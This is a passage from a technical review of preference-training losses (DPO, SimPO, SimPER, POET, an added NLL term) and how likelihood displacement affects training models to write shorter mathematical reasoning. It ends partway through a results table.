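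For example, the model might give a token that appears in both traces a probability of 95% in the preferred trace and 90% in the rejected one. Training changes the token's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability, with a strength proportional to one minus the probability. The preferred trace therefore pushes the logit up with a strength of 0.05, and the rejected trace pushes it down with a strength of 0.10. If the model treats the two contexts as nearly the same, the stronger downward push lowers the logit in both, and the token becomes less likely even in the preferred trace.

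Yuan and colleagues derive this result for a simplified model and two responses that differ in one middle token. Training doesn't change the likelihood of the tokens before the difference, because their gradients cancel. The differing token in the preferred response becomes more likely, and each shared token after it becomes less likely, assuming it was more likely in the preferred response to begin with. A longer shared ending makes the total decrease larger. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a very small model from 2019, by training it to label the sentiment of tweets. When the response was just "Positive" or "Negative", the correct label became more likely. When both responses continued with "sentiment", the correct response became less likely, and its likelihood fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement".

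Two solutions to a mathematics problem share more than an ending, including equations, intermediate steps and symbols, as Oh and colleagues point out. *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from pairs built to shorten reasoning. In one, the problem is to find how much meat 24 hamburgers need if 8 hamburgers take 3 pounds. The preferred and rejected traces both divide 3 by 8 to get 0.375 pounds, then multiply by 24 to get 9. Training pushes the likelihood of these two calculations up in the preferred trace and down in the rejected one.

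In pairs chosen for length, the rejected trace is often correct too, and in Hong and colleagues' data it always was. Much of the reasoning that the loss makes less likely is therefore sound. A long trace also tends to repeat itself. If it does a calculation once and then checks it twice, the calculation appears three times on the rejected side and perhaps once on the preferred side. Ideally, training would make only the repeats less likely, but DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens and has no separate term for repetition.

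*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a technical report on the Ling models, describes preference pairs with identical reasoning and different formatting. The developers computed the loss only on the formatting, to avoid making the shared reasoning less likely. Reinforcement learning can cause a related problem when it penalises a whole trace that contains good steps.

### Finding the pairs responsible

Shared wording is only a rough guide to which pairs cause displacement. Razin and colleagues looked for a better one in the model's hidden embeddings. A hidden embedding is the list of numbers into which the model converts the text so far, and from which it calculates the next token's probabilities. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions in the preferred response, and H⁻ the sum for the rejected one. Their centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

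CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − |H⁺|²

A high score predicts that the likelihood of the preferred response will fall. The formula has the same form as the condition for a fall in the previous section, with embeddings in place of gradients. Computing the score takes one pass over the data and no training.

To test it, they ranked the pairs in two chat datasets by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained separate models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on each group. On the dataset UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more its preferred responses lost likelihood, without exception. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred responses gained likelihood. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement.

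High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the inner products between embeddings of different responses, which are nearly always positive (more than 99% of them for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback). In the extreme case where every embedding is the same unit vector, a pair with 1,000 preferred and 4,000 rejected tokens scores 4 million minus 1 million, or 3 million. With the lengths swapped, the score is 4 million minus 16 million, or −12 million. In length pairs, the rejected trace is always the longer one, so by this measure they tend towards displacement.

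Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, accept that pairs of similar responses are a source of displacement but object to discarding them, because they may still contain useful information. This objection is especially relevant to training for efficient reasoning, where pairs of correct solutions that differ mainly in length are similar by design. A strict filter could remove much of the data that teaches a model to be brief.

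### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so whatever probability the preferred trace loses, other traces gain. Razin and colleagues showed this by training models on a single prompt with one-word responses, in which the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1% on average, and "Yes" was among the responses that gained most. The result was less bad when they trained the Llama 3 model to prefer "Yes" over "No". The probability of the exact token "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but it went to variants such as "yes" in lower case.

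They explain the first result by the geometry of the model's token vectors. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the hidden embedding. Training on this pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes most of their shared negative meaning, and the resulting vector may point towards something else.

A small example with made-up vectors shows how far this can go. Let the first number in each vector stand for agreement and the second for some other feature:

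| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−3, 1) | −1 | 85% | 13% |
| Never | (−4, −1) | −6 | 5% | below 0.01% |
| Yes | (3, 0) | +3 | 10% | 87% |

The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (1, 2), and each token's logit changes by the inner product of its vector with that difference. "No" has become much more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the model now answers "Yes".

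The same thing can happen with whole responses. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests, marked refusals as preferable to compliance, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO to make it refuse more often. Its refusal rate on the training requests instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models showed similar drops on requests held back from training. The models had already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Making one refusal less likely in order to favour another made refusals less likely in general. Training on a small subset of the pairs with low scores on a length-adjusted version of CHES prevented the drop.

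A preference pair made of two correct solutions that differ in length resembles a pair made of two refusals. In each case, both responses are acceptable and have much in common, but training makes one of them less likely. By analogy, training on length could make correct reasoning as a whole less likely. The analogy is imperfect, because two correct solutions of very different lengths may differ more than two short refusals do.

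Another explanation of where the probability goes is based on how models turn logits into probabilities. Pushing down one option raises the logits of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely option gains the most. Suppose a model gives three options 70%, 20% and 10%, and training pushes down a fourth that had almost no probability. After a step of size one, the three options have 80%, 14% and 6%. The second and third become less likely although training never penalised them. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* reports earlier experiments that also tracked responses similar to those in the training pairs. None of these became more likely during DPO, and the probability went to the output in which the model had been most confident. *VPO*, a paper on preference training for reasoning, describes confidence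 falling in both responses in a pair while unrelated tokens gain probability.

The squeezing effect is weaker when the model was already likely to write the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this to explain why DPO often works better on responses that the current model has just written than on responses from elsewhere. Length training usually starts from the model's own traces, which should weaken the squeezing. However, the pairs normally stay fixed while training makes the rejected traces less likely. Later updates therefore lower the probability of traces that the model would already rarely write, and the squeezing should grow.

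The effect of squeezing on accuracy depends on whether the most likely continuation leads to a correct answer. Concentrating probability on that continuation could even raise the accuracy of a single answer on problems the model usually solves. But when the model solves a problem only one time in five, the most likely continuation may well lead to a wrong answer, and the model may stop producing correct attempts.

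### How often both traces fall in length training

Pan and colleagues measured how the likelihoods of preferred and rejected traces changed when models were trained on pairs built to shorten reasoning. They used DeepSeek's small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and sampled 16 traces for each training problem. The preferred trace was a correct one that was short in both tokens and steps. The rejected trace was either a correct one with at least five more steps and 1.5 times as many tokens, or a wrong one that was longer than the preferred trace. They followed 1,000 pairs through training with DPO. Both traces lost likelihood in 75.4% of the pairs, and both gained in 21.2%. In only 3.4% did the preferred trace gain likelihood and the rejected one lose it, as intended. Under SimPO, both traces moved in the same direction in 85.6% of the pairs, which leaves 14.4% with the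 intended result.

By this count, displacement is the normal outcome for such pairs under DPO, at least in these small models on mathematics. Both log-likelihoods rose in 21.2% of the pairs, so a longer rejected trace doesn't always lead to displacement. Under the single-pair formulas, both can rise only if the preferred trace has the larger gradient, though updates for other pairs could also have raised both. The count records only whether each log-likelihood rose or fell, so a fall of 0.1 counts the same as a fall of 50. The percentages also combine pairs whose rejected trace is correct with pairs whose rejected trace is wrong.

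Some evidence suggests that these falls did harm. In a separate comparison, Pan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs in which the preferred trace was the shortest correct one. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.4% on MATH-500 and from 54.8% to 51.3% on AIME 2024, a loss of about one problem on AIME. Adding an NLL term to the loss prevented both drops with the same pairs, so the loss function probably caused them. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell by only 0.2 points when Hong and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on a smaller set of pairs, so DPO doesn't always cause a noticeable drop.

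### When a fall is harmless

Preference training can make one good trace less likely without making good reasoning less likely overall. A trace with a log-likelihood of −200 has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, so the model would almost certainly never write that exact trace again, and a fall to −210 makes no direct difference. The total probability of good traces is more important, and it could rise even as this particular trace becomes rarer.

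The argument has a precise form. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, point out that a preference for one answer over another concerns the total probability of that answer, added up over every trace that could lead to it:

p(answer) = sum over all traces of p(trace, answer)

The correct preference loss would compare these totals. Nobody can compute them, because the number of possible traces is astronomical, so developers substitute the probability of the one trace they happened to sample. The substitute can fall while the total rises. To see this, imagine a problem with few enough traces to list:

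| | Before training | Harmless fall | Harmful fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred trace | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Other correct traces | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Wrong traces | 40% | 35% | 65% |
| Chance of a correct answer | 60% | 65% | 35% |

The preferred trace loses half its probability in both cases, and its log-likelihood can't tell them apart.

For efficient reasoning, the relevant target is the total probability of traces that are both correct and short. If the total instead included all traces to an answer, it would be the same for any two traces that reach the same correct answer, so the margin would always be zero and the ideal loss would contain no information about length. The objection still applies to the narrower total, since one short correct trace can become less likely while the group as a whole becomes more likely.

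Zhu and colleagues treat the single sampled trace mainly as a source of noise. Long traces vary so much in length and likelihood that the gradient depends heavily on which one the developers happened to draw. Their method, BVPO, mixes this gradient with one from answers that the model gives with its reasoning switched off:

combined gradient = α × (gradient with traces) + (1 − α) × (gradient without traces)

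The second gradient doesn't depend on any sampled trace, so setting α to 0.5 cuts the variance due to sampling to a quarter. It also adds bias, because answers without reasoning are an imperfect guide to answers with it, and the best α balances this bias against the variance. In experiments, BVPO beat the best alternative by up to 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions. It also raised the models' average on six mathematics tests by up to 4.0 points, although the training data contained only general conversation. These results support the claim that single traces are noisy, but they don't settle the question about displacement, because noise raises the preferred trace's likelihood in some updates and lowers it in others, whereas a similar and longer rejected trace lowers it repeatedly.

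Some fall in likelihood is also to be expected because of how developers collect the traces. *MaPPO* (2025) attributes to Rafailov and colleagues an argument that DPO must lower the likelihood of the preferred response. If responses come from the reference model, the average log-ratio of their trained likelihood to their reference likelihood equals minus a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, which is never negative. For example, if the reference model writes two traces equally often and training shifts the odds to 60:40, the log-ratios are +0.18 and −0.22, which average −0.02 even though the favoured trace has become more likely. The argument therefore makes a fall inevitable only for preferred traces that are typical of the reference model. The shortest correct trace out of 16 isn't a typical sample, so its likelihood can rise while the likelihoods of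 the other 15 fall.

Experiments on chat models give the objection some support. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared the likelihood of better responses with how often a judge preferred the model's output to GPT-3.5-Turbo's, and found that making the better responses more likely didn't reliably improve results. Razin and colleagues also think displacement may often be benign in general instruction training, since DPO has worked well there.

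Evidence from mathematics supports the opposite conclusion. Oh and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model with SimPER, a preference loss that compares average likelihoods differently from SimPO. After about 25,000 steps, accuracy on MATH collapsed and the log-likelihoods of both the preferred and the rejected solutions dropped sharply. Restraining only the updates from rejected solutions prevented the collapse, while restraining only the updates from preferred solutions did not, so the likely cause was that training pushed down the rejected solutions too strongly. The pairs contrasted correct solutions with incorrect ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether, or how soon, training on pairs of short and long correct traces would lead to a collapse.

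### Telling harm from harmless movement

The most direct way to test whether displacement did harm is to sample new answers before and after training. No one can add up the probabilities of all short correct traces, but the share of new samples that are correct and within a token limit estimates that total. With 16 samples for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, sampling noise is small enough to detect a change of about two percentage points. If the share of short correct answers has risen and the share of correct answers of any length has held steady, the displacement was harmless on those problems, however much the probabilities of the training traces fell.

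Sampling shows the result but not the cause, which developers can investigate by tracking the log-likelihoods of traces kept out of training, sorted into short correct, long correct and wrong ones. The log-likelihoods of all three groups may fall, for the reason that applies to any samples from the reference model, so how the groups compare matters more than whether they fall. It is a bad sign if the wrong traces lose less likelihood than the short correct ones. A fair comparison between correct and wrong traces requires similar lengths, because a longer trace has more tokens over which to lose likelihood.

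*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose likelihood drops steeply. A fall of 10 in the log-likelihood of a 1,000-token trace could come from a drop of 0.01 at every token or a drop of 10 at a single token. In the second case, the model has almost stopped using that token at that point in the trace. It may have switched to a synonym or abandoned a necessary step. One can check by having the model continue the trace many times from just before that token and measuring how often it still reaches the right answer.

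Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. Oh and colleagues split the change in accuracy into problems that the model newly solves and problems that it used to solve but now fails. A gain of two points on MATH-500, for example, could come from 10 newly solved problems and no losses, or from 60 newly solved and 50 lost. Oh and colleagues found substantial losses under SimPER even though overall accuracy rose. Counting the problems that the model solves at least once in many attempts can also help detect squeezing. A model that has settled on one approach to each problem can keep its average accuracy while it stops solving problems that it used to get right one time in ten.

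## What the loss rewards and what the model generates

Likelihood displacement is part of a wider problem. A preference loss scores two fixed traces, but the trained model writes new ones when it answers. A good score on the fixed traces therefore doesn't guarantee that the model becomes more likely to generate short, correct traces.

### One pair, different rankings

Suppose that, partway through DPO training, the two traces in a pair have these values:

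| | Preferred trace | Rejected trace |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Log-likelihood, reference model | −320 | −790 |
| Log-likelihood, model in training | −300 | −800 |
| Log-ratio | +20 | −10 |
| Average log-likelihood, model in training | −0.30 | −0.20 |

With β at 0.1, DPO scores the chosen trace at +2 and the rejected trace at −1. The margin is 3, and the loss and the weight on further updates are both about 0.05, so the pair has almost no further effect on training. The chosen trace also has the higher total log-likelihood, −300 compared with −800. But the rejected trace has the higher average log-likelihood per token, as it did under the reference model, and training has only narrowed the gap from 0.12 to 0.10.

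DPO's ranking can differ from the others because its score measures change from the reference model, which isn't used when the trained model answers. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, examined training pairs from the chat dataset UltraFeedback that DPO's score ranked correctly. In almost half of them, the rejected response had the higher average log-likelihood.

DPO can also make much smaller updates on a pair while the rejected response still has the higher total probability. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. In their example, β is 1 and the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 3 higher than the chosen one. Training reduces that gap to 1, which gives DPO a margin of 2 and cuts the weight on further updates from 0.5 to 0.12, although the rejected response is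 still likelier. Their method, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral whenever it gives the rejected response the higher probability, which raises the weight in the example to 0.73. On tests of general instructions, HyPO's average relative improvement over DPO was 41.2%.

Premature satisfaction should be rare in pairs built to shorten reasoning. In the worked pair, the reference model already assigns the preferred trace a log-probability 470 higher than the rejected one, mostly because the preferred trace has fewer tokens. HyPO and DPO have the same loss in such cases.

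### SimPO and the average log-likelihood

SimPO removes the reference model and scores each trace by its average log-likelihood:

score(y) = β × log p(y) / (number of tokens in y)

loss = −log σ( score(y⁺) − score(y⁻) − γ )

The number γ is the margin by which the preferred trace must lead before the loss falls to 0.69, the value at which DPO training starts. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the preferred trace in the worked pair scores −0.6 and the other scores −0.4, so the loss is 1.46 and the weight on further updates is 0.77. SimPO training would therefore still make large updates on this pair, even though DPO training on it is nearly finished.

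Meng and colleagues argue that the average is approximately the metric that guides generation. Their examples are beam search, in which software extends several partial answers at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones, and multiple-choice tests, in which researchers compare the likelihoods of the options. They also argue that length biases totals. If the preferred response is longer, a loss that compares totals has to inflate the probabilities of that response's tokens to raise its total above the shorter one's. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, repeats the claim that SimPO's score matches the generation metric.

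SimPO beat DPO on two chat benchmarks, by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries. Both parts of the loss improved the results. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with SimPO won 21.5% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. Without γ it won 16.8%, and without the division by length it won 11.9%, less than DPO's 15.1%. The model trained without the division wrote long, repetitive text.

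These results support SimPO as a training method, but they don't show that the average matches what a model generates. Another experiment by Meng and colleagues suggests that the match is loose. As they raised γ, SimPO's score ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell.

A model can also rank pairs accurately by relying on a trivial difference between the responses. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), only one response had a reasoning block in 88.1% of the pairs for an 8-billion-parameter model. That model ranked about 98.5% of pairs correctly after the first 14% of training and improved by only 0.7 percentage points over the rest. A larger model, for which only 1.3% of pairs differed in this way, settled at 92.6%. The smaller model's high accuracy probably reflects the missing blocks, so it is little evidence that the model learned to reason better.

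The required margin causes a further difficulty in reasoning. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the preferred trace's average log-likelihood per token must exceed the rejected trace's by 0.5. This average can't be higher than zero, so if the rejected trace stays at −0.20, even a preferred trace whose tokens all had probability 1 would lead by only 0.20. Training can meet the requirement only by making the rejected trace much less likely. If the preferred trace stays at −0.30, the rejected one must fall to −0.80, which lowers its total log-likelihood from −800 to −3,200. This may be one reason why SimPO, too, often lowers the likelihood of the preferred trace in pairs built for length.

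### SimPER

SimPO's results depend on the choice of β and γ. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, removed both:

loss = −exp(average log-likelihood of y⁺) + exp(average log-likelihood of y⁻)

The exponential of the average log-likelihood is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It is the inverse of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. In the worked pair, the geometric means are 0.74 for the preferred trace and 0.82 for the rejected one, so the loss is 0.08. The loss would be −1 if the model gave the preferred trace a probability of 1 and the rejected one a probability of 0.

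SimPER differs from SimPO mainly in how it weights updates. DPO and SimPO apply one weight to both traces in a pair. SimPER weights each trace by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so the downward push on the rejected trace weakens as that trace becomes less likely. At an average log-likelihood of −2, the weight is 0.14. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues expected this to protect the preferred response, and its likelihood fell less under SimPER than under SimPO at any setting they tried.

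SimPER also did better than SimPO on mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model scored 51.0% on GSM8K after SimPER, compared with 31.5% after SimPO and 38.7% after DPO. SimPER outscored SimPO on all four models compared, by 5 to 19 points. The models were trained on general chat data, so the scores measure how well they kept their mathematical ability. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, CPO, an older loss with an NLL term, scored 67.4%, compared with 68.6% for SimPER. Much of SimPER's advantage may therefore come from keeping the preferred response likely, which other losses can also do.

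The fading weight isn't a complete safeguard, since the collapse in accuracy that Oh and colleagues observed happened under SimPER.

### What sampling follows

The main objection to the argument for the average is that reasoning models don't normally use beam search. They sample one token at a time, and the software never compares finished traces. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Hong and colleagues sampled from their models at a temperature of 0.6, and Meng and colleagues sampled their AlpacaEval 2 responses at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9.

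At a temperature of 1, the chance of drawing a given trace depends only on its total log-likelihood, so the preferred trace in the worked pair is e⁵⁰⁰ times as likely as the rejected one, even though its average log-likelihood per token is lower. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the more likely tokens at each step. At 0.6, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% becomes about 91% and 9%. This changes the probability of every trace, but sampling never divides a trace's log-likelihood by its number of tokens.

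A model can write long traces often even if each one is extremely unlikely, so the total for a single trace isn't the generation target either. The length of a trace depends on many local choices, such as whether to stop or check the answer again. Suppose a model stops with 20% probability each time it has an answer, and otherwise runs another check. It will run four extra checks on average. If training raises the probability of stopping to 50%, the average falls to one.

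This large change in behaviour barely affects the losses. In a hypothetical pair, the preferred trace has 1,000 tokens and stops at its first answer, while the rejected trace has 4,000 tokens and runs four checks before stopping. The new stopping probability alone widens DPO's margin by 0.19 with β at 0.1, and SimPO's by 0.002 with β at 2. Small changes to the probabilities of thousands of other tokens can lower either loss much more. The fall in the loss is therefore a poor guide to how much the reasoning has shortened.

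### When length is the lesson

In chat data, the preferred response is often the longer one. SimPO divides each response's log-likelihood by its length, which helps to stop the model from learning that longer is better. In pairs built for efficient reasoning, however, developers want the model to learn to prefer the shorter trace. If two correct traces have the same average log-likelihood, SimPO gives them the same score, even if the rejected one is ten times as long.

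SimPO can still shorten reasoning, because the rejected traces contain more backtracking and repeated checks, and training makes those less likely. This is a side effect, since the score does not reward shortness itself. Hong and colleagues found that SimPO shortened reasoning less than DPO did, though they used a learning rate ten times lower for SimPO.

Using the total log-likelihood without a reference model wouldn't solve this. The preferred trace in the worked pair leads by 500, so with β at 0.1 the margin would be 50. Both the loss and the updates would then be practically zero, even if the model kept writing long traces. DPO avoids this problem because its reference model makes every pair start at a margin of zero, whatever the lengths.

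### DPO's sensitivity to length

Length affects DPO again as soon as training begins, because a trace's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. Suppose training lowers the log-likelihood of every token in both traces by 0.01. The log-ratio becomes −10 for the 1,000-token preferred trace and −40 for the 4,000-token rejected trace. With β at 0.1, the margin is 3 and the loss is 0.05, the same as in the worked pair, even though the model has learned nothing about which reasoning is better and the preferred trace has become less likely.

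Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied this sensitivity in chat models, where it makes responses longer. They compare how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the probability of each response. The ratio between the two is

(sensitivity to p(y⁺)) / (sensitivity to p(y⁻)) = p(y⁻) / p(y⁺)

A longer response usually has a lower probability, so the loss is more sensitive to it. According to Liu and colleagues, DPO therefore raises the probability of the preferred response when it is longer. When the rejected response is longer, DPO mainly lowers that response's probability, which doesn't necessarily make the shorter one more likely.

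The formula exaggerates the imbalance. In the worked pair, it makes the loss e⁵⁰⁰ times more sensitive to the likelihood of the rejected trace than to that of the chosen one. But training changes the model's parameters, and the loss is equally sensitive to the two log-likelihoods. The imbalance in training comes from the gradients of the log-likelihoods with respect to the parameters, which tend to be larger for longer traces.

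Their method, LD-DPO, gives full weight to the tokens in both responses up to the length of the shorter one, and multiplies the log-probabilities of any later tokens by a number α between 0 and 1. If the rejected trace in the worked pair had a log-likelihood of −200 over its first 1,000 tokens and −600 over the rest, an α of 0.5 would change its total from −800 to −500. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the later tokens.

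Liu and colleagues tested LD-DPO on the base and chat versions of three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. LD-DPO's responses were 7.8% to 37.9% shorter than DPO's, and it had the highest adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all six cases. Much of this reduction in length only reversed the increase that DPO had caused. Responses from the chat version of Llama 3 averaged 326 tokens before preference training, 393 after DPO and 308 after LD-DPO.

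It is unclear whether the method would shorten reasoning. Discounting the extra tokens only in rejected responses reduced Llama 3's average length from 393 to 351, which is encouraging because the rejected trace is always the longer one in pairs built for length. However, much of the repeated checking occurs late in a long reasoning trace, and a low α would weaken the training signal against those tokens.

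### The influence of early tokens

DPO and SimPO also give every token within a trace the same weight, although some tokens affect the outcome far more than others. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, focus on the first tokens. The model's predictions are least certain there, and the rest of the response depends on those tokens, so an early mistake can spoil all of it. But the first 50 tokens of a 4,000-token trace make up only 1.25% of the terms in its score.

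To see how early quality is decided, they cut the preferred and rejected responses in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points. They had a model complete each opening several times and scored the completions with a separate reward model. Even short openings from preferred responses led to better completions than those from rejected responses. The gap grew as the openings got longer, but by less and less.

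Their remedy, POET, cuts both responses in each pair to the length of the shorter one and then applies the usual loss. It resembles LD-DPO with α set to 0. In theory, comparing openings of equal length leads to the same best model as comparing whole responses, if each opening's score includes the expected value of what follows. POET leaves that value out because it can't be computed directly, and assumes that it differs little between the two openings. When Xiao, Chen and colleagues tested whether cutting responses changed which one was better, the original order held in 91.4% to 98.5% of pairs, depending on the models and data.

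Adding POET to DPO changed the AlpacaEval 2 results as follows:

| Starting model | Adjusted win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 12.9% to 24.7% | 10.6% to 17.7% | −11% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 16.9% to 28.4% | 14.4% to 21.4% | −15% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 65.9% to 70.4% | 63.3% to 58.2% | −19% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 78.4% to 79.7% | 76.1% to 72.2% | −13% |

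The gains were large for the base models. For the instruction-tuned models, the result depends on whether one adjusts for length. Of these, the Llama 3 model dropped from 36.3% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard. POET doesn't always shorten responses. When combined with SimPO, it made the two base models' responses 9% and 11% longer.

Equal weights can also favour one part of a response over another. *Reasoning Matters* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, found that DPO on whole responses behaved much like training on the final answers alone. To correct this, it adds a second comparison that keeps the preferred answer fixed and varies only the reasoning before it, which isolates how well each piece of reasoning supports the answer. Pairs of correct traces already share an answer, so the answer alone can't distinguish them. But the same comparison could show whether a short trace supports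 the answer as strongly as a long one.

POET's assumption is harder to defend for pairs built to shorten reasoning than for chat, where the opening usually shows which response is better. Two correct reasoning traces may start equally well and differ mainly in what happens after the first answer, and cutting the longer one removes most of that difference. In the worked pair, POET would discard 3,000 of the rejected trace's 4,000 tokens. The preferred trace would still include the point at which the model stops, so the model would still learn something about when to stop. The cut would also remove the imbalance in token counts that contributes to displacement. But the loss would lower the probability of the rejected trace's opening, which may contain a good solution.

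## Keeping the preferred trace likely while still shortening it

One way to stop the preferred trace from losing likelihood is to add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term to the loss, which directly raises the trace's likelihood. The term needs almost no extra computation, because DPO already computes the log-likelihood of the preferred trace. In one set of experiments on shortening, adding it to DPO restored the accuracy that DPO alone had lost and also made the reasoning shorter. Another group concluded that the term makes it harder for a model to learn to be brief, and got its shortest reasoning with a loss that omits it.

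### Where the NLL term comes from

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added the term to DPO to make a model more accurate, and length played no part in their pairs. They had Llama-2-70B-Chat, a chat model with 70 billion parameters, write 30 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, and they paired correct solutions with wrong ones. Their loss for each pair was

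loss = DPO loss − α × log p(y⁺) / (number of tokens in y⁺)

The added term is α times the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred solution. They tried α from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1, with β at 0.1. After training on 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, they generated solutions with the new model, built new pairs from them and trained again, with the previous round's model as the reference.

They ran the same procedure on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The accuracies after one round, with the same pairs for each loss, were:

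| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| DPO with the NLL term | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |

On GSM8K, the combined loss gained 17.5 points, more than the separate gains from fine-tuning (9.6) and DPO (6.2) put together. Fine-tuning first and then running DPO didn't have the same effect, presumably because nothing in the second stage preserves what the model learned in the first. Further rounds raised GSM8K accuracy to 81.6%. On MATH, the combined loss beat plain fine-tuning by only 0.9 points, so most of the gain there may come from imitating correct solutions.

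On GSM8K, as expected, the preferred solutions became less likely under plain DPO, especially after fine-tuning, and more likely with the NLL term. The margin widened in every case. On MATH, plain DPO made the preferred solutions slightly more likely but still didn't improve accuracy, so likelihood displacement can't be the whole reason DPO failed there.

The term doesn't always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) added it to a version of DPO for models that solve mathematics problems over several turns, and performance got worse. The paper's explanation is that the term can make both the preferred and the rejected responses more likely, which contributes to a collapse in the variety of the model's responses over repeated rounds of training. Similarly, when Pang and colleagues fine-tuned on the preferred solutions alone, the likelihood of the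 rejected solutions rose almost as much as that of the preferred ones.

### How much weight the term needs

The gradient formulas for a single update explain both results. In the earlier example in which both traces became less likely, the squared sizes of the preferred and rejected gradients were 4 and 9, and their inner product was 5. The NLL term adds to the weight on the preferred gradient. If k is that extra weight as a multiple of DPO's own weight, the changes become

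change in log p(y⁺) ≈ C × ((1 + k) × 4 − 5)

change in log p(y⁻) ≈ C × ((1 + k) × 5 − 9)

In units of C, this gives:

| Extra weight k | Preferred trace | Rejected trace | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −2.75 | +2.75 |
| 0.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 1 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| 3 | +11 | +11 | 0 |

The preferred trace becomes likelier once the extra weight exceeds 0.25 times the DPO weight. Above 0.8 times, the rejected trace becomes likelier too, and above 3 times, the gap between them shrinks. This happens because the traces have so much in common that pushing up the preferred one raises the rejected one even more (by 5 for every 4). The useful range in this example is roughly 0.25 to 0.8 times the DPO weight, and it will differ from pair to pair.

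The effect of a given α depends on the length of the preferred trace. Oh and colleagues explain that the term increases the weight on that trace by α divided by its number of tokens. DPO's own weight is β × σ(−margin), which is 0.05 at the start of training if β is 0.1. With α at 1, a preferred trace of 150 tokens gets an extra 0.0067, so k starts at 0.13. One of 1,000 tokens gets an extra 0.001, so k starts at 0.02.

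In both cases k grows during training, because DPO's weight shrinks as the margin widens while the NLL weight stays the same. For the short solution, k passes 0.25 at a margin of about 1, but for the longer trace it does so only at about 3.2, when DPO's weight on the pair is already small. A developer who uses Pang and colleagues' setting on long reasoning traces may therefore get much weaker protection than Pang and colleagues did.

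This may be one reason Oh and colleagues found so little benefit. They used the same α and β on pairs of correct and wrong solutions, with three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. Averaged over MATH-500 and GSM8K, accuracy was 61.1% with DPO and 61.3% with the NLL term added. They also stopped each run based on accuracy on held-out problems, which would have ended the plain DPO runs before further training damaged the models.

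### The NLL term in training for shorter reasoning

Pan and colleagues tested the term on pairs built to shorten reasoning, using DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. Besides their own ChainPrune pairs, they rebuilt pairs in the style of two earlier methods. The Kimi-style pairs, named after the model Kimi k1.5, prefer the shortest correct trace. The DAST pairs rank traces against a length budget that depends on the problem's difficulty. The token counts below cover correct answers only:

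| Pairs | Loss | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
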